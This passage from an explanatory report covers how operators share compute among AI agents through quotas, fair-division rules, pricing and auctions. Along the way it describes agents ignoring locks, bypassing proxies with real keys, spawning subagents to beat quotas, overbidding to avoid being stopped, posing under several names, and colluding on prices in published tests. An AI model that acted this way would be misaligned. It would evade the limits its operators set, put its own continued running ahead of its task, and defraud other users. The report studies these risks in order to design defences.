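Greed cannot explain this waste, so even a well-meaning agent may waste its share of a group budget. But imposing rules from outside did not always help. When Wang and colleagues made three models try every problem briefly before returning to any of them, all three did better at coding, but the results for mathematics and abstract reasoning were mixed. An equal split also failed badly when the budget was very small. GPT-5.5 would have had only 38 tokens per mathematics problem, too few to solve almost anything. An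 operator with a small quota may likewise do better to let a few agents finish than to give every agent too little.

### Limits that do not depend on the agent

A limit in a prompt works only if the agent understands, remembers and chooses to follow it. The fork rule shows that such a limit can be enough when everyone benefits from obeying. The Cursor agents often failed to respect their lock, though nothing suggests they were hostile. An agent that wants more than its share has another reason to ignore such a rule.

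A limit outside the agent avoids these problems only if the agent cannot bypass it. If an agent behind a proxy also holds the account's real key, it can call the provider directly. The operator should therefore keep that key in the proxy and give each agent a separate one that works only there. A memory cap set by the operating system also does little to restrain an agent that has permission to change it.

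An agent can also get around a per-agent quota by starting subagents. If each agent may make three calls a second, an agent and its five subagents can together make 18. Lee and colleagues avoid this by defining a fair share that divides capacity equally between jobs, then between the agents within each job. With 12 model servers and four jobs, each job is entitled to three servers. If a job grows from three agents to six, it is still entitled to three servers, so each agent's share falls from one server to half a server.

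### Making it less costly to lose

Even under a well-enforced shared limit, agents have a reason to compete if one can take almost all the capacity. Suppose two agents share 60 calls a minute and normally get 30 each. If one floods the service, it can gain almost 30 calls and leave the other with almost none. If the operator guarantees each agent 20 calls, neither can gain or lose more than 10.

The guarantee wastes calls if unused ones expire. Lending them to the other agent avoids the waste, but then an agent that disables its rival gets all 60 calls again. The operator could lend out an idle agent's share but withhold the share of an agent that stops unexpectedly. Lee and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure and Google already sell reserved model capacity, though to customers rather than to individual agents.

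Saving progress reduces the other loss, that of work already done. If the three agents that died in the HiveMind incident had saved every 5,000 tokens, each would have lost about 2,500 tokens of work on average instead of 45,000. An agent that cares only about its task would then have less reason to compete for resources, just as hourly saves weakened the reason to hoard in the earlier example.

ToolSched suggests that saving state can be quick. It saved a copy of the agent's files before every command. Each copy took 0.05 seconds on average, though one took almost 30. It had to restore files after only nine of 1,946 commands. But each copy used about 600 MB of disk space and did not include running programs, so the agent had to supply commands to restart them.

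The claim that these measures would make agents less aggressive rests on design reasoning rather than experiments. The tests of HiveMind and ToolSched measured failures and speed, not whether agents attacked each other. Saved state might do little to reduce aggression in an agent that values its own running process more than its task. A direct test would let agents stop one another's processes and vary only whether a stopped agent could resume its work and whether it kept a guaranteed share of resources.

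## Can prices, auctions and fair-division rules allocate resources among agents?

A fixed quota for each agent is simple, but it wastes capacity when agents need very different amounts. An operator can instead divide a resource according to agents' requests, or charge for it. Both approaches depend on what agents report, so they work well only if agents can't gain by misstating their needs or how much they value the resource.

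### Fair shares without money

Max-min fairness divides a resource equally, except that no agent gets more than it asks for, and the agents that asked for more split any surplus equally. Suppose three agents ask for 10, 30 and 80 units out of 100. An equal split would give each 33.3, but the first agent asked for only 10, which leaves 45 each for the other two. The second asked for only 30, so the third gets the remaining 60.

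If the second agent asked for 80 units, it would get 45, which is 15 more than it needs. It therefore has no reason to exaggerate unless it wants a reserve. If it does, it benefits from the extra units, and the third agent's share drops from 60 to 45. The rule limits hoarding but doesn't prevent it, since every agent can still claim at least a third of the supply.

*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends this rule to multiple resources. An agent's dominant resource is the one it holds the largest share of, and the scheduler always runs the next task from the agent with the smallest share of its dominant resource.

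The slides for the talk *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* give an example with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of agent A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, so its dominant resource is memory. Each of agent B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so its dominant resource is processors. A gets 3 processors and 12 GB, enough for three tasks, and B gets 6 processors and 2 GB, enough for two. Each has two-thirds of its dominant resource. If each had half the machine instead, A could run only 2.25 tasks and B 1.5.

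The rule has these properties if resources are divisible and each agent's tasks need resources in fixed proportions:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Share guarantee | With n agents, each can get at least 1/n of at least one resource |
| Strategy-proofness | An agent can't do better by lying about what its tasks need |
| Envy-freeness | No agent would prefer another's allocation |
| Pareto efficiency | No agent can get more without another getting less |
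| Single-resource and bottleneck fairness | If there is only one resource, or all agents mostly need the same one, the rule reduces to max-min fairness |
| Population monotonicity | When an agent leaves, no other agent's allocation shrinks |

It does not guarantee that adding hardware leaves every agent at least as well off. No rule can provide that guarantee while also satisfying the share guarantee and Pareto efficiency.

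Strategy-proofness matters because people already cheat schedulers. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy. Some users therefore ran loops that did no useful work, and a coding agent could write such a loop in seconds.

Trading can be easier to manipulate. Suppose A and B each start with half of each resource and trade in a perfectly competitive market. A ends up with 91% of the memory and B with 55% of the processors. If B falsely claims that its tasks need 2 GB of memory each, its share of the processors rises to 60% and A's share of the memory falls to 80%.

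### Charging for congestion

A congestion price charges each user for the delay or loss it causes others. In the earlier example of five agents sharing a service that slows down with use, the best total was 6 units, but the agents settled on 10. A charge of 4.8 per unit, the harm one more unit does to the other four, makes each agent choose 1.2 units, for a total of 6.

The agents benefit from the charge only if they get the money back. After paying it, each keeps 1.44, compared with 4 when use was free. A fixed refund of 5.76 each raises this to 7.2, the most that all five can have at once.

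To set that charge, the operator has to know what the service is worth to the agents. The Kelly mechanism avoids this by letting bids set the price. Each agent offers a payment and receives a share of the capacity proportional to it, so the price per unit is the total of the bids divided by the capacity. Earlier work, described in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), proved that the mechanism is fully efficient if agents treat the price as given. If they anticipate how their own bids move the price, the loss is at most a quarter of the possible value.

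### Bidding for two GPU slots

Suppose three agents each want one of two GPU slots and bid 10, 7 and 4 credits. In a uniform-price auction, the two highest bidders win and both pay the highest losing bid, which is 4. If each bid equals what a slot is worth to that agent, the winners gain 6 and 3 credits.

Truthful bidding is best here because an agent's bid determines whether it wins, but not what it pays. The second agent would still pay 4 if it bid 5, but if it bid 3, it would lose the slot and its gain of 3. The third agent could win by bidding 8, but it would then pay 7 for a slot worth 4 to it.

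This changes if one agent wants both slots. Suppose it values the first slot at 10 and the second at 7, while its only rival values a slot at 4. If it bids truthfully, it wins both for 4 each and gains 9. If it bids for only one slot, there is no losing bid, so the price is zero and it gains 10. The other slot then goes to the rival, although the first agent values it more.

A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction removes this incentive by charging each bidder for the loss its bids impose on the others. The first agent would pay 4 in total for both slots, the amount its rival loses, and would gain 13. Truthful bidding can still be a mistake when winners pay their own bids, when a budget has to last for several auctions, or when bidders collude.

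Language models don't always bid truthfully, even when doing so is their best strategy. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four older models in auctions where the highest of three bidders won and paid the second-highest bid. The item was worth up to $49 to each bidder. On average, the models underbid by between $0.50 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and $5.30 (Gemma 3 27B). When the price rose in steps and the models only had to decide whether to stay in, the average shortfalls were between $0.10 and $1.20. More capable models already bid close to truthfully, so this problem is probably shrinking.

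### An auction for model calls

Model providers mostly sell priority in two or three fixed-price tiers, according to *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents an auction in which users bid to move a request from the back of the queue to the front.

A server saves work by processing requests that begin with the same text together, so serving requests strictly in order of bid would be slow. The auction instead groups these requests and serves the group with the highest average bid first. Harris and colleagues prove that keeping the groups together achieves at least half the value of the best possible order. They also prove that, with VCG payments, truthful bidding is optimal within a single batch.

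However, an agent that bids truthfully in every batch may spend its budget too early. The researchers therefore built an automatic bidder that lowers all its bids when it spends faster than planned and raises them again when it spends more slowly.

The auction was tested on a real model server with 1,024 waiting requests and invented values. When the values were drawn independently, the auction raised total value by 12% to 18.6% over a schedule that ignored bids, with almost no effect on speed. Ranking requests purely by bid achieved more value but made the average wait for a first word up to 12 times as long. The test shows that the auction is practical to run, but it did not examine how language models would bid.

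### Markets made of agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose, but do not test, giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents could spend on computing power, data or priority. The aim is that no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. The researchers acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more skilfully, so equal budgets may not produce equal results.

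Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, built a market in which agents buy a partly finished task, work on it and sell it to the next agent. The agent that finishes the task collects the reward. On research questions, the market succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 48% for a single agent using the same model. A single agent with a larger model reached 79% at about ten times the cost. The market's success rate fell to 40% when agents learned to bid by a different method.

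Competition was also essential. In a simpler test, some steps had only one possible buyer, which offered almost nothing. The agents before it went bankrupt because they could not cover their costs, and the chain collapsed. Adding rivals at every step fixed this, although some bidding methods needed four agents per step instead of two.

In the market described in *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for the right to act, pay rent, and disappear if their wealth falls below zero. New agents, partly modelled on the successful ones, replace them. On mathematics problems, a population of deliberately limited agents improved from 15.9% correct to an average of 43.9%, and to 57.0% in the best run. A single agent without those limits scored 51.9%, which the market beat only in its best run. In a test on financial questions, removing the auctions lowered the average score from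 52.5% to 48%, while removing the new agents that correct past failures lowered it to 26%. Replacing agents therefore seems to have mattered more than the bidding.

| Rule or system | Who or what chooses the bids | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min fairness | No bids | Proofs, and everyday use in operating systems, data centres and networks |
| Dominant-resource fairness | No bids | Proofs, cluster tests and simulations |
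| Fixed-price priority tiers | Customers choose a tier | Deployed by model providers |
| Auction by Harris and colleagues | The researchers, using invented values | Proofs and a test on a real server |
| Market by Gemp and colleagues | Small networks trained to bid | Experiments in simulated markets |
| Market by Qi and colleagues | A formula, once, when an agent joins | Experiments on benchmark tasks |
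| Currency proposed by Tomašev and colleagues | Users' AI agents | None yet |

Other systems also give agents little opportunity to bid strategically. *Agora* (2026) calculates each agent's bid from its estimated chance of success and its cost, and *IEMAS* (2026) runs its auction on predicted costs and quality. These systems can show whether an auction assigns work well, but not whether a language model would manipulate it.

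### When an agent must win to stay on

Suppose the third agent in the GPU auction has 20 credits and will stop running unless it wins. It bids all 20, even though its task is still worth only 4. It wins, pays 7 and displaces the agent whose task is worth 7, so the value of the completed work falls from 17 to 14.

The third agent bid honestly, because continuing to run is worth 20 credits to it. But the auction measures what the agents want, which differs from what the operator wants. If all three agents have 20 credits and must win, they all bid 20, and chance decides who gets the slots. The winners pay everything they have, and the bids don't show whose work matters most.

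An early lucky win can also give an agent a lasting advantage. Suppose two equally good agents start with 10 credits each and bid everything they have for one slot each round. The winner pays the loser's bid and earns 12 credits from using the slot. A coin toss decides the first round, which leaves the winner with 12 credits and the loser with 10. The winner then outbids the loser in the next round, pays 10, earns 12 and has 14. The loser never gets the slot, so it can't show that it would use it equally well. If it also pays 1 credit a round in rent, it runs out of credits after ten rounds.

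The experiments give only limited evidence of such accumulation. In some of the runs by Qi and colleagues, wealth concentrated on agents that kept producing record results. But when the researchers added a generalist with access to every tool, its lineage briefly grew, then shrank back to one agent while specialists multiplied. This offers limited reassurance because bids were fixed, so a rich agent could not use its wealth to outbid others. In *BLAST* (2026), language-model agents traded radio spectrum. Auction results were slightly more unequal than with simple rule-based traders when the agents' needs differed, but about the same when their needs were equal.

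An operator could avoid both problems by guaranteeing each agent the resources for basic operation outside the auction. An agent that lost an auction would then wait instead of stopping. The operator could also give agents equal credits that expire and are periodically replaced, so that one lucky win wouldn't decide all later rounds. But an agent that tries to maximize its running time could still overbid for extra capacity.

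### One owner with several names

Two agents that share 100 units equally get 50 each. If one of them registers as four agents, the units are split five ways and that agent controls 80. Dominant-resource fairness has the same weakness, because it prevents agents from gaining by lying about what their tasks need, but not by registering under several names. Equal credit allowances have it too, since four names would collect four allowances. A fixed price per unit avoids the problem, because 80 units cost the same under one name as under four.

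Per-owner accounting solves the problem by dividing capacity between owners first, just as dividing it between jobs first removes the gain from starting subagents. Each owner gets 50 units, so the four names get 12.5 each. Per-owner accounting is fairly easy on a company's own machines, where the operator can record who started each agent, including subagents.

In an open market, one person can also pose as several owners. Tomašev and colleagues suggest lasting digital identities for agents and proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a unique human. These measures would stop one person from collecting several shares, but they would not prevent collusion between two people or determine how much a company with a thousand agents should get.

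A new name can also erase a bad reputation. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a used-car market in which one dishonest agent controlled several of the 12 sellers. Whenever the reputation of one of these sellers fell below 0.3, the agent replaced it with a new seller that started at 0.8. The agent earned less than 5% of all revenue when it controlled three sellers, and 10% to 17% when it controlled nine. Buyers therefore avoided many of the bad offers, but they also bought less, with bids falling from about ten per round to six. On a shared machine, an agent that has lost priority for flooding a queue could return under a new name, unless penalties apply to its owner.

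### When bidders cooperate

In a pricing test that Anthropic published in August 2026, three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost competed as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

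When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic also counts this as collusion, but matching alone is weaker evidence because fierce competition can also lead to equal prices. Anthropic does not report how far the matched prices were above cost.

Agents don't always keep prices high. In another simulation by Karten and colleagues, five firms saw some of their rivals' past prices and competed for customers who each compared three firms. With Gemini 3 Flash, 87% of the firms went bankrupt, mostly after cutting prices below cost to undercut one another. With GPT-5.4, 67% went bankrupt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, none did, and prices averaged nearly twice the unit cost. Whether agents collude or bankrupt each other therefore depends on the model as well as the market. The price cartels in Vending-Bench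 Arena also varied by model.

Unlike sellers, agents bidding for compute would collude to keep prices low. If the third agent in the GPU auction stays out, the two winners pay nothing instead of 4 credits each. They could each give it a credit for staying out, or let it win a later auction. Copies of one model might settle on low bids without discussing it.

Yao and colleagues showed that language models can cooperate in this way. Two agents using the Kelly mechanism would each bid 0.5 in equilibrium and earn 0.5. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents that if both cut their bids by the same factor, their shares would stay the same and they would pay less. The agents then lowered their bids together towards about 0.1, at which each earns 0.9. Because the agents were given the strategy, the test doesn't show that they would find it themselves.

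Low bids do little harm if one operator owns all the agents and the most urgent job still gets the highest bid. They become harmful when they no longer reflect urgency. For example, if three agents all bid 1, the operator can't tell that one job is worth 10 and another only 4. With outside customers, the operator also loses revenue and may not notice that it needs more capacity.

A minimum price limits what bidders can gain by colluding. Hiding individual bids may also help, since in tests by Yao and colleagues, larger groups came close to full cooperation only when agents could see each other's actions rather than just the total. Banning private messages would probably not be enough if a public list of bids let agents coordinate as the sellers did. Neither Gemp and colleagues nor Harris and colleagues tested their auctions against collusion, and both name it as a problem for future work.
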